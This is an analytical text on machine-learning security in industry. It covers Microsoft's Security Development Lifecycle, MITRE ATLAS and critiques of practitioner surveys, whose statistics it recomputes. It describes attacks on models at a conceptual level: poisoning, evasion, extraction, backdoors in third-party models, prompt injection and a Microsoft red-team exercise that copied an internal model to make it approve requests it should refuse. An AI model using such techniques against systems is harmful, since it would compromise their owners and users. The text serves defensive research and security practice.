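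The ranking of attacks adds up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one. The list of fields also adds up to 29 and puts 23 organisations in security-sensitive fields, not 22. The tables for size and method of building models add up to 28. The authors may have counted one organisation twice, but they don't explain the discrepancy. Removing any one answer from the ranking would leave poisoning first and extraction second, though it could create a tie further down.

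The tables also record only one answer per organisation, although Kumar and colleagues usually spoke to two people with different jobs at each one. They do not explain how they settled disagreements. The interviews are good evidence that most of these organisations were unprepared, but they cannot support fine comparisons between attacks.

### A process that began with a worm

Kumar and colleagues proposed extending Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to machine learning. The SDL is a process for building security checks into each stage of software development. Microsoft created it because developers had been addressing security late.

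In July 2001, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Code Red spread through computers that ran Microsoft's web server. It exploited a mistake in a single line of code that let an attacker take control of a machine by sending more data than the program had reserved memory for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* recounts that a phone call at 2 a.m. woke Steve Lipner, Microsoft's head of security response, with the news. Another worm, Nimda, followed the same year.

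Michael Howard, who trained Microsoft's engineers in security, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms made some customers reconsider using the web server. Microsoft now stood to lose business because of its own insecurity, which is when a company takes security seriously, according to Anderson's economic argument. Late in 2001, the developers of .NET, a Microsoft platform for building programs, paused their work to hunt for security bugs. In January 2002, Bill Gates emailed all employees to make trustworthy software the company's priority.

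According to Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft then halted all new software development for two months. Other accounts describe a narrower or shorter halt. Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice* reports that the whole Windows division moved to security work in February, and eWeek reports that more than 70 development teams left their projects that month for training. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) describes a month-long course for most developers, during which work on Windows Server 2003 almost stopped. The safest reading is that the halt lasted one to two months and centred on Windows.

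Windows Server 2003 was already in testing, and engineers had to squeeze security work that belonged in design and programming into a few weeks. Lipner and Howard (2005) acknowledge this in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* and call the timing a historical accident. The work therefore came late for the product under development as well as for those that customers already had.

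The SDL, which Microsoft began in 2004, spreads the same work over the whole project. A security adviser joins the team when planning starts. During design, the team makes a threat model, which lists what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it, how likely harm is and what would prevent it. While writing the program, developers follow coding standards, scan the code for known kinds of mistakes and feed the program malformed inputs to see whether it fails. They review and test the code again when it is complete. Two to six months before the software is finished, a separate security team judges whether it is ready for customers. After release, developers investigate each reported weakness and change their tools or training to prevent similar ones.

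Microsoft's security specialists considered threat modelling the most valuable part because it can prevent bugs. They valued simulated break-ins at the end of a project less. Lipner and Howard argued that if such a test found many bugs, the team should return to the earlier stage that had let them through instead of only fixing them and releasing the product.

In 2005, Lipner and Howard thought it too early to claim that the SDL worked, although Microsoft had issued only one security bulletin for its new web server in two years. Kumar and colleagues cite later evidence that reported vulnerabilities fell 45% from Windows XP to Vista and 91% from SQL Server 2000 to 2005. These figures compare Microsoft's own products before and after the SDL, but much else changed between versions. They also omit undiscovered vulnerabilities. Still, the falls are large, and 122 organisations had adopted the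 SDL in some form by 2020.

### Twelve gaps

To adapt the SDL to machine learning, Kumar and colleagues compared it with ordinary software security and identified twelve gaps.

| When it matters | Missing for machine learning | Counterpart in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Catalogue of attacks | MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods |
| Development | Secure coding guidance | Standards for languages such as C and Java |
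| Development | Analysis tools | Programs that find faults in code, with or without running it |
| Development | Security logs | Records of events such as a new program starting |
| Development | Detection and monitoring | Detection rules in a format that analysts can share |
| Deployment | Automated security tests | Checks each time developers build the software |
| Deployment | Red teaming | Independent teams that attack a system to test it |
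| Deployment | Transparency centres | Secure sites where outsiders inspect source code |
| Under attack | Tracking and scoring | A public register of vulnerabilities with severity scores |
| Under attack | Response plans | Procedures for isolating infected machines |
| Under attack | Forensics | Methods for tracing the cause and the culprit |
| Under attack | Repair | Regular patches |

Kumar and colleagues wanted security guidance for machine learning to depend on the consequences of failure, as it does for ordinary software. There, a weak source of random numbers is unacceptable for protecting secrets but good enough for numbering the programs running on a computer. Under similar guidance for machine learning, a team could leave a furniture classifier undefended without ignoring security.

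In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, the American non-profit organisation behind ATT&CK, released the missing catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from other organisations. MITRE relaunched it in 2021 as ATLAS, a public database that arranges attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal and method. The first version had 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021). By May 2026, ATLAS had about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*.

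In one case from 2020, Microsoft's own red team repeatedly queried an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources, built a working copy and searched the copy for mistakes. The team then used those mistakes to make the original approve requests it should have refused. CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but this one was an authorised exercise, so not all 57 case studies are crimes. The database's growth also reflects more effort to document attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

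Analysts who think these attacks look futuristic can now check the evidence for each one. Since September 2025, ATLAS has labelled techniques by maturity, using "feasible" for those that have worked only in research (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Kumar and colleagues had also wanted analysts to see ordinary and ML-specific attacks together. ATLAS is separate from ATT&CK but shares its structure. The October release of ATT&CK itself added AI-focused techniques (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026).

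The consultancy Thoughtworks placed the ATLAS catalogue in its "Assess" category, below "Trial" and "Adopt", in *MITRE ATLAS* (April 2026). This is one firm's judgement, but it suggests that teams were not yet using ATLAS routinely.

Progress on guidance has been partial. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* gives data scientists countermeasures to specific attacks, and by 2022 the company had added material on machine learning to the SDL. *Microsoft SDL* (2026) still describes the process as "expanding" to cover AI-specific concerns. On tracking, Microsoft's 2020 announcement reported the first entry in the public vulnerability register for an ML component of a commercial product. Microsoft also published its own scale for judging the severity of attacks on models, but one company's scale does not give the industry a common score.

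Testing tools have advanced too. The project that Cunningham and Dotter describe produced software for simulating attacks on AI systems, which MITRE planned to release publicly. Its first scenarios used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The software helps fill the gaps in automated testing and red teaming, but not for poisoning, the attack that most worried the organisations in 2020. MITRE has also begun publishing rapid reports on major AI incidents. These can help defenders respond, but each organisation still needs a plan for isolating its own models.

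CyberDefenders claims that most teams do not log queries to detect model extraction. It gives no figures, but the claim is consistent with the survey by Naveed and colleagues.

After an attack, forensic investigators may need the model file, the training data, the queries and records from the surrounding software, but they can examine only what the team kept. A customer of an online service may not have access to all of these. Repair can also be difficult. Microsoft could stop Tay by taking it offline, but a company cannot easily withdraw a model that already runs on customers' phones. A replacement model may share the old weakness, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, so the team has to test the new model for resistance to the attack as well as for accuracy.

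## Two surveys of what practitioners know about attacks

Microsoft's interviewers recorded one answer per organisation, so their counts do not show what an individual engineer or data scientist knows. Two surveys questioned individuals instead. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of 83 practitioners and concludes that awareness of attacks and defences is relatively low. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals and concludes that people with a background in security worry more about ML-specific attacks. The first conclusion holds up reasonably well, though on evidence other than the paper's awareness score. The second depends on calculation errors.

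### Who answered in 2020

In a pilot study, Boenisch and colleagues asked 32 students and 41 people reached through AI-related companies to describe in their own words the threats and countermeasures they knew. Two researchers sorted the answers separately and agreed almost completely. The resulting list of four attacks and 14 defences became the core of the main questionnaire.

The four attacks were inversion, impersonation, poisoning and evasion. In an impersonation attack, someone imitates a person's data record, for example to gain access in that person's name. Extraction was not on the list and came up only in the descriptions of three defences: delaying the model's answers, rounding them, and watermarking (training a model to react to a secret trigger so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy). The questionnaire also described inversion as trying to "extract information from your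 ML model", so some respondents who knew only about extraction may have ticked inversion. The survey therefore does not measure how many practitioners know about extraction, although it ranked second among the attacks that organisations feared in Microsoft's interviews.

The main survey ran from July to October 2020. The researchers advertised it on their institutions' websites and social media accounts and in machine-learning groups on Reddit and LinkedIn. Of the 1,471 people who clicked the link, 94 completed the form, and removing the students left 83.

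Most of the 83 respondents worked in Europe, and 49 had only one to three years of experience with machine learning. More respondents named academic research as a field of work (48) than industry, though they could name several fields. Only 27 listed deployment and maintenance among their daily tasks, so many respondents may never have run a model that an outsider could attack.

The respondent quoted in the paper's title explained in the full comment that the systems were mainly for research, not production. Never thinking about attackers may be a reasonable choice in that position, but the title leaves out this explanation.

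### How the awareness score works

Boenisch and colleagues took their definition of awareness from information security research, where it means knowing the threats, knowing the countermeasures and understanding why they matter. Their score covers the first two. For each attack, respondents read a short explanation and chose one of three answers: they had implemented solutions against it, they knew it but had not implemented any, or they did not know it. The questions about defences had the same form.

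The explanations helped people who knew an attack by another name. They also made the test easier, because recognising a description takes less knowledge than recalling a threat unprompted. Nobody checked the answers, so a respondent who had once seen the word "poisoning" in a headline could honestly claim to know it.

The researchers used factor analysis to combine each respondent's 18 answers into one score. If people who know about poisoning also tend to know about inversion and data provenance (the recording of where training data came from), factor analysis treats that pattern as the effect of a single hidden quantity, here awareness. It then calculates how closely each answer follows that quantity. This closeness, called a loading, was highest for inversion, at 0.669. The researchers dropped five items with loadings of 0.45 or less and calculated the scores from the remaining 13.

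The raw scores ran from −1.55 to 2.21, a range of 3.76. The researchers then rescaled them:

awareness = (raw score + 1.55) / 3.76

The least aware respondent therefore gets 0 and the most aware gets 1, however much either of them knows. The median was 0.389, and the middle half of respondents scored between 0.173 and 0.522. Because the scores are relative to other respondents, the median does not mean that a typical practitioner knows 39% of what they ought to know. If the top scorer had not finished the survey and the next-best raw score had been 1.5, the median would have risen to about 0.48 even though no one knew more.

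The scale cannot show that awareness is low, either, because its scores are useful only for comparing respondents with one another. Raw factor scores average zero by construction, which puts the average respondent at 1.55/3.76, or about 0.41. Even a survey of leading experts on poisoning would have a lowest and a highest scorer, with the average somewhere in between.

Even for that purpose, the score depends on a peculiar choice of items. Nine of the 13 concern defences, including several techniques for protecting privacy. Respondents gained credit for knowing homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, but none for knowing adversarial training. Adversarial training was left out because answers about it did not correlate closely enough with the other answers, a test that does not measure importance. A specialist in evasion who had little interest in privacy could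 therefore get a mediocre score.

The score may also mix knowledge with action. If "implemented" counted for more than "familiar", as the order of the answers suggests, an engineer whose employer had no use for a defence would have scored lower than an equally knowledgeable one whose employer had installed it.

### What went with awareness

Of the 83 respondents, 24%, or about 20 people, knew none of the four attacks, even after reading the explanations. This is the best evidence of low awareness, and it does not depend on the scale.

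So about three quarters of respondents recognised at least one attack, whereas only five of the 28 organisations in Microsoft's interviews claimed a working knowledge of the subject. The two results are compatible, because recognising a description of poisoning is much easier than knowing how to deal with it. Boenisch and colleagues cite the interviews as agreeing with their own finding, but the two agree only in general direction, not in the numbers.

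The researchers compared the awareness score with six other variables to find out who scored higher. For importance and experience, they used a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference or correlation at least as strong as the one observed if none really existed, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence that one does. The p-values here are adjusted for running several tests on the same data.

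| Compared with awareness | Result | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance given to model security | *r* = 0.073 | 0.62 |
| Years of work with machine learning | *r* = 0.36 | 0.005 |
| Building custom models or tools | Higher awareness | 0.018 |
| Level of education | No clear difference | 0.827 |
| Size of company | No clear difference | 0.109 |
| Work with personal data | No clear difference | 0.194 |

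Experience was the factor most clearly related to scores, but the correlation was only 0.36, and many experienced people scored low. Respondents who built their own models or tools also did better than those who only applied existing libraries. In a random pair with one person from each group, the builder would have the higher score about two times in three. Both results fit how respondents said they had learned. Nearly three quarters mentioned practice and about two thirds self-study, but only 30% mentioned university courses.

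The survey found no effect of education, but it included few people without a postgraduate degree for comparison. Sixty-eight of the 83 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, and only two had stopped at secondary school. The result also concerns the level of a degree, not its content, so a course on poisoning could still help.

For company size, the p-value before adjustment was 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The respondents were split into nine size groups of five to 15 people each, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Boenisch and colleagues doubt that this result would hold more widely.

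Surprisingly, the 54 respondents (65%) who called the security of their models important or very important knew hardly more than the others. They may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Boenisch and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's introduction, which said the survey was about security, may have influenced the answers.

Self-selection can also hide a connection, among practitioners in general, between caring about security and knowing the attacks. Imagine 100 practitioners, half of whom care about security. Of the 50 who care, 30 know the attacks (60%), compared with 20 of the 50 who don't care (40%). If everyone takes the survey except 17 people who neither care nor know, then 20 of the remaining 33 who don't care know the attacks (61%), and the connection no longer appears in the results. Fewer than 7% of visitors completed the form, so something like this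 may have happened, and the survey is weak evidence that caring about security does not lead people to learn about it.

The share of practitioners who knew none of the four attacks in 2020 was probably higher than the survey's 24%. The researchers did not pay participants, because they wanted to avoid people who would click through for a reward, and they accepted that this might attract those already interested in the subject. People who recognised none of the attacks also had a reason to give up halfway. The large number of beginners might have raised the figure, but a much larger survey by Kaggle, a website for data scientists, found a similar proportion of people with less than three years' experience.

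### Knowing an attack without defending against it

Between 10% and 20% of respondents said they had implemented measures against an attack. The questionnaire option was "Yes, I have implemented solutions to prevent this type of attack", and the figure caption reports it correctly. The paper's text wrongly describes these respondents as having "already implemented an attack", for example to test their own defences, although the survey never asked whether they had attacked their own models.

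Correctly interpreted, the figure bears on why security comes late. More than half of the respondents had at least heard of each attack, and at most about a fifth had done anything against it. For any one of the four attacks, then, at least three respondents in ten knew about it and had no defence in place, so ignorance cannot be their reason. The questionnaire did not ask why they had no defence, but some had no public system to protect, and others may have worked for firms that would bear little of the loss.

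Respondents knew some defences much better than others. Up to half had used measures from ordinary security or data work, such as access control, secure servers and removing suspicious training data. Far fewer had used adversarial training, delayed answers or rounded outputs, although many knew of them. Most did not know of differential privacy, homomorphic encryption or watermarking. About half had heard of TensorFlow Privacy, a free library for differentially private training, and fewer knew the other seven libraries on the list.

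Some respondents said that their IT department or whoever deployed the model handled its security, but in companies of every size there were cases in which nobody did. Respondents from the same kind of company could therefore report no defence of their own either because a colleague had built one or because nobody had.

The appendix contains another error. It gives a correlation of 0.635 between years of experience and the importance people attached to security, which would be the strongest result in the study. But it also gives a p-value of 0.57, which is impossible for a correlation that strong among 83 people. A correlation of about 0.06 would fit that p-value, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. If so, more experienced respondents knew more about attacks but didn't consider security more important.

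### Twelve professionals

Kakkad and colleagues published their survey in February 2026, using older data. They recruited participants with posters at a March 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for students and alumni of their university. Twenty-four people responded, and the researchers chose 12 who worked in machine learning or security. Each received $5 for a ten-minute questionnaire. Nine had worked in security and ten with machine learning, so most had experience of both.

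The eight participants who had worked with neural networks chose from a list the attack that best described what someone might do to such a network. Five chose poisoning, two chose altering the input to cause a wrong prediction, and one chose reverse-engineering the model, the closest option to extraction. Because all of these attacks are possible, the answers show which one participants considered most typical, not whether they were aware of the others. Poisoning had also come first in Microsoft's interviews, but the order of the other two means little here, since extraction would have come second if one person had chosen it instead of altering the input.

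Eight of the 12 participants expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy most, two expected the largest effect to be on time, and two on performance. The majority's expectation is reasonable for adversarial training, which can lower accuracy, but limiting queries or recording where the training data came from does not affect accuracy. A team that expects every security measure to make its model less accurate may reject some that would not.

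Five of the 12 participants said they had come across a security vulnerability in a machine-learning project. Many of their descriptions concerned data privacy or ordinary information security, and one concerned reverse-engineering devices that contain a model. Another participant said that attackers could easily evade the step in which a defensive system picks out the features it will judge. Only this description clearly resembles one of the attacks in the 2020 survey, so the five had not all seen adversarial machine learning at work.

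Seven participants kept up with new threats, mostly through social media, and one read papers from a research conference on the subject. The others may hear of a new attack only when it becomes news.

### Does a security background lead to more concern?

Kakkad and colleagues compared the participants' concern with their work experience and education in security, machine learning and privacy. They reported that concern was connected to security work experience, security education and privacy education, and recommended more security teaching for ML engineers.

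It is unclear which question they used to measure concern. The number they give belongs to the statement that machine learning is essential in today's computing, which has nothing to do with attacks. The answers in the appendix, which range from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant", fit a different question, about how relevant security is to machine learning. That question is closer to concern, but it is about the whole field rather than the participant's own system.

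Running six tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of the backgrounds made any difference and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Only one of the published values is lower, the 0.001 for privacy education. But the formula printed beside it gives 0.177, so none of the six results is significant after the correction.

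The same check affects the paper's contrast between studying privacy and working in it. In both the text and the summary table, privacy education is associated with concern and privacy work is not. But the formulas in the appendix give 0.177 for education and 0.010 (printed as 0.06) for work. By the researchers' own standard, they should have reached the opposite conclusion.

A more basic mistake makes both versions wrong. Kakkad and colleagues meant to use Fisher's exact test, a method for small samples. The test keeps the size of each group and the total for each answer fixed, then adds up the probabilities of all possible tables that are at least as unlikely as the observed one. They calculated only the probability of the observed table, which is nearly always small. For example, the chance of getting exactly 50 heads in 100 fair coin tosses is only 8%, but that result isn't evidence that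 the coin is biased.

For security work, the 12 answers can be distributed in 3,960 ways, and 48 of them (1.2%) produce the observed table. But tables no more likely than the observed one account for 80% of the 3,960 ways, so the correct p-value is 0.80 and the result is ordinary.

| Background | Published value | Correct p-value | "Extremely relevant", with this background | "Extremely relevant", without it |
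|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 0.017 | 0.80 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| ML work | 0.101 | 1.00 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Privacy work | 0.06 | 0.43 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| ML education | 0.056 | 0.07 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 7 |

None of the correct p-values is below 0.05, even without the Bonferroni correction. (The row for ML education is less certain, because the appendix labels its table with the number of a question about neural networks.) The direction of the differences doesn't support the claim either. A third of the participants with experience of security work called security extremely relevant, the same share as among those without it. The share was lower among people who had studied security than among those who had not. There were too few participants to conclude that studying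 security makes people less concerned, but the results give no evidence that it makes them more concerned.

Self-selection probably raised the level of concern in this sample. People who go to a cybersecurity conference, see a poster about attacks on machine learning and write to the researchers are likely to find the subject relevant already. Eleven of the 12 chose one of the top two answers, and nobody chose "not relevant". Because the answers varied so little, the survey could have missed a real connection between background and concern in the wider profession. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and that many participants had ties to one university. Their advice to teach ML engineers about security may still be good, but it needs other evidence.

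### Little newer evidence on awareness

No larger survey of awareness of these attacks seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still cites Boenisch and colleagues, who collected their answers five years earlier, when it describes practitioners' awareness as low. Two larger surveys are older and focus on other questions. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), with 139 participants, mainly asked which threats people had encountered and feared. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023), with 271, compared the attacks that researchers study with the way companies use AI. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) examined how developers perceive and deal with risks in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

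*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports a survey of industry workers, each paid $20, who all claimed to be at least partly familiar with adversarial attacks. The researchers were surprised, but took the answers as a sign that the participants had the relevant background. That may be right, since many were engineers who worked on algorithms or testing. But people paid for their opinions on a subject may also have been reluctant to admit that they had never heard of it. The result does not show that the ignorance of 2020 had disappeared by 2024, because such results can depend heavily on whom researchers recruit and what they ask.

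Awareness may well have risen since 2020, if only because the people surveyed by Boenisch and colleagues have gained experience. The 49 who had worked with machine learning for one to three years would now have worked with it for about seven to nine if they stayed in the field. But many others have entered the field since, and nobody has asked them the same questions.

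## Surveys of 139 and 271 practitioners: attacks seen, feared and dismissed

Many respondents to Boenisch and colleagues' survey had no defence against attacks they knew of, perhaps because they thought nobody would attack them or an attacker could not reach the model. Kathrin Grosse and Lukas Bieringer led two larger surveys that help to test this explanation. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, they and three colleagues asked 139 practitioners which attacks they had seen and which they feared. In a later survey, they asked 271 practitioners how much of their systems outsiders could reach.

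### Who the 139 participants were

The researchers first recruited from their own contacts, then sent direct messages to members of online groups for ML practitioners. One group was for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, free software for attacking and defending models, so people interested in security are probably overrepresented in the sample. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the subject or considered it irrelevant to their field. Adding nine people who had seen no attacks would hardly change the results, but others may have ignored the message for the same reasons.

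Other features of the sample probably lowered the number of attacks reported. Thirty-five participants were academics without industry experience. Fewer than half of the 139 had models that had been in production for a year or more, and outsiders can do little to a model still in development.

Of the participants, 82% said they had taken a lecture or intensive course in machine learning, 34.5% in security and 28.7% in adversarial machine learning. The survey used this as its measure of knowledge, so it would count someone who had attended one lecture years ago but not an engineer who had taught herself about poisoning. This matters because most of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents had learned through practice and self-study.

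### Twenty-four incidents, five of them ML-specific

Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. The researchers asked them to describe the most severe case.

| What they described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to ML | 6 |
| Stolen computing power, botnets or intercepted traffic | 4 |
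| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Only five people (3.6% of the sample) described an ML-specific attack, and some of those cases may have been accidents. Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers flooded a recruitment system with applications to find out what worked.

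One of the two poisoning cases was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees were labelling training data for a system they thought might replace them. The participant said they would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Because labelling the data was their job, they could do this without technical skill or a break-in.

The count could also be too low. Seventeen of the 24 had seen more than one circumvention, and eight had seen more than four, but each described only the worst, so someone who wrote about stolen computing power may also have seen evasion. Another participant reported elsewhere in the questionnaire that users had tested comments to learn what triggered an abuse filter and had shared the results. That is preparation for evasion, but it is not counted among the five.

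### Which attacks they feared

Before mentioning any particular attack, the researchers asked participants to name the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI. They counted 52 mentions of data leaks and other data problems, 35 of ordinary security and 21 of ML-specific security. Seven participants named poisoning, three named evasion and one named model stealing. About half (49.6%) rated their risk of an attack in the next 12 months low or very low, and 17.2% rated it high or very high.

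Participants then read short descriptions of six attacks, including one the researchers had made up, in which poisoned data deletes the model after training. They rated each attack's relevance to their work on a four-point scale from irrelevant to very relevant and explained their answers.

| Attack | Average rating | Most common reason for concern | Most common reason for dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
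| Poisoning | 2.37 | Relevant to their application (10) | Outsiders cannot reach the training data (14) |
| Evasion | 1.99 | Harm to the model's performance (11) | Attackers cannot reach the input data (11) |
| Backdoors | 1.76 | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | Data breach (21) | Not relevant to their use (10) |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | Loss of intellectual property (8) | Not relevant to their use (13) |
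| Made-up attack | 0.26 | Not analysed | Not analysed |

Poisoning ranked first, as it had among the 28 organisations in Microsoft's interviews. But it was also the first attack listed in the questionnaire. The researchers could not shuffle the order, and they suspected that respondents had grown tired and given later attacks lower ratings.

The averages understate how relevant participants thought the attacks were, because they count people who gave no rating. The researchers apparently scored these people below zero, since a 1-to-4 scale cannot otherwise produce an average of 0.26. A low average can therefore mean that participants considered an attack harmless or did not understand its description.

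Many of the dismissals were sensible. One participant's training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, so outsiders had little chance to tamper with it. Others replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. People worried about model stealing mainly for commercial reasons, such as the money spent on training or the advantage to a competitor, which don't apply to a model that is useful only inside one company.

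Five participants dismissed evasion as irrelevant because they confused it with other attacks. One wrote that training data is usually of high quality, but evasion changes the inputs to a finished model and works regardless of how good the training data is. Six others considered evasion relevant but said it was not a security problem, and one suggested that the model might fit its training data too closely. A team that holds this view might collect more data without asking who could profit from the errors.

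### Does knowledge make people more concerned?

The 40 participants who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning rated all five real attacks higher than the other 99 did. For evasion, the averages were 2.65 and 1.73. For the made-up attack, the difference was small enough to be chance, so the 40 were not simply giving every attack a higher rating.

The way the researchers treated missing ratings could explain much of this difference. Suppose that the people who rated evasion gave it 2.8 on average in both groups, and that each missing rating counted as −1. If 5% of those with a course and 25% of the others gave no rating, the averages would be

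0.95 × 2.8 − 0.05 = 2.61 and 0.75 × 2.8 − 0.25 = 1.85

These are close to the published figures, even though people with an opinion were equally concerned in both groups. The missing-rating percentages are invented, but people who have never studied an attack are more likely to answer "I don't know". The course may have helped participants form an opinion without making them more worried.

Even if people who had taken a course really were more concerned, the course may not have been the cause. Someone who already worries about attacks has a reason to study them, and the researchers compare the relationship to the chicken and the egg. A person's job may also lead to both the concern and the course. The 15 participants who worked in IT security rated backdoors at 3.0, compared with 1.6 for everyone else, and they were probably more likely than the others to have taken a course on attacks.

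For concern to protect a system, it also has to change what people build. The researchers counted how many of seven measures each participant's organisation used. The average was 3.45 for participants who had taken a course and 2.72 for the others. The text of the paper gives a p-value of 0.0024 for this difference, which would be strong evidence, but the appendix gives 0.05. The test statistic in the appendix corresponds to about 0.05, so the evidence is borderline.

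The seven measures included documentation, guidelines and human review, which organisations adopt for many reasons besides attacks. They were also the organisation's measures, not the participant's, and a company that tests its systems for security may hire people who have studied attacks or pay for its staff to study them. To show that teaching engineers about attacks changes what they build, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves' systems a year later.

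### How much outsiders can reach

Whether a defence is worth having depends on what an attacker can reach, and academic threat models make assumptions about this. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared these assumptions with practice in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) by asking 271 practitioners about their own projects. They recruited people who worked directly with models or data and excluded those who only used products such as ChatGPT. About half of the respondents had models in production.

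A third of the participants (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs to the model and see the outputs, but kept the training data and the weights closed. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to any of these, and another quarter skipped at least one of the questions.

Asked who could access their training data, 71.6% of participants said that outsiders could not, and 6.6% said that anyone could. Data that are closed to outsiders can still be poisoned if they came from the internet, because an attacker could alter them at the source before the company collected them. Among participants whose training data were closed to outsiders, more than two in five took at least 1% of the data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters.

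The share of public data is only an upper limit on what an attacker controls. If half of a company's training data comes from the web and an attacker can alter 1% of the pages, the attacker controls 0.5% of the training set. In 13 of the 16 academic poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues examined, however, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered even more.

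Grosse and colleagues also concluded that, in practice, 10–30% of the training data rarely comes from public sources. This result is partly due to their questionnaire, whose options jumped from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", leaving no choice for participants between 15% and 25%. The stronger objection to the academic work is that attackers seldom control a whole public source.

Backdoors can also come from third-party models, which 48.1% of participants trained further on their own data. An attacker can hide a backdoor in such a model without access to that data, so securing the data doesn't prevent the attack.

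How exposed participants were to evasion depends on how much the attacker has to know. Many academic attacks use the model's weights to calculate which change to the input will work best, but only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders access to both the weights and the inputs. The figure rises to 34.6% for attacks that only require sending inputs. Those attacks work by trial and error, so the number of attempts matters, as it does for extraction.

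| Queries an outsider can make | Share of participants | Evasion papers that need this many | Extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most interfaces allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries, whereas most papers studied attacks that need a number in between. Grosse and colleagues call this a mismatch, but it protects fewer systems than the word suggests. An attack that needs 1,000 queries works against every interface that allows more, or 24% of the sample. A limit of 1,000 queries would stop many published attacks, but a sixth of the participants had either no limit or one above 100,000.

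Outsiders could see the model's outputs in 44.5% of systems, and in 35.3% they could also choose the inputs, which most extraction attacks require. In 4.1%, outsiders had access to the model itself and would not need to extract it. Roughly one system in ten showed outsiders its outputs but did not accept their queries. Few researchers have studied how much of a model an attacker can copy by watching the answers to other people's queries.

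Limiting users to fewer than 100 queries does not always protect a model from extraction. An attacker who sees the model's output probabilities needs only 51 queries to copy a logistic regression with 50 features. Of the participants, 27.2% worked with inputs of 10 to 100 features, but Grosse and colleagues do not say how many of their models were as simple as logistic regression.

The survey covered code less thoroughly than data and models. Of the participants, 90.5% wrote some of their own code, 88.8% used open-source code and 36.5% used proprietary tools. An attacker who tampered with a popular library could therefore affect many projects, for example by changing the order in which a program reads its training data. But the researchers did not ask who could alter the code or whether participants checked it.

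Years of work in AI security did not correlate with how many queries participants allowed or how far they opened their data and models. The researchers ran 56 tests with a strict threshold, so they could have missed a weak relationship. Still, this is further reason to doubt that knowledge alone changes what people build. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model, application or industry may determine access instead. For example, a company that sells predictions through an interface has to accept queries, however well its engineers understand extraction.

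### The case for giving attacks a low priority

The two surveys support a reasonable argument for postponing or omitting defences against ML-specific attacks. Practitioners report few such attacks, many systems give an attacker too little access to carry them out, and a criminal can often get the same result more easily by ordinary means. Of the 24 incidents in the survey of 139, ten were data breaches or ordinary attacks and five involved evasion or poisoning. One participant's organisation had been hit hard by people who used its computers to mine cryptocurrency. An engineer with a spare week might reasonably work on access controls before adversarial training.

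Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues developed this argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). (This is Hyrum Anderson, not the Ross Anderson who wrote about security economics.) The paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar where Grosse presented survey results and several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess.

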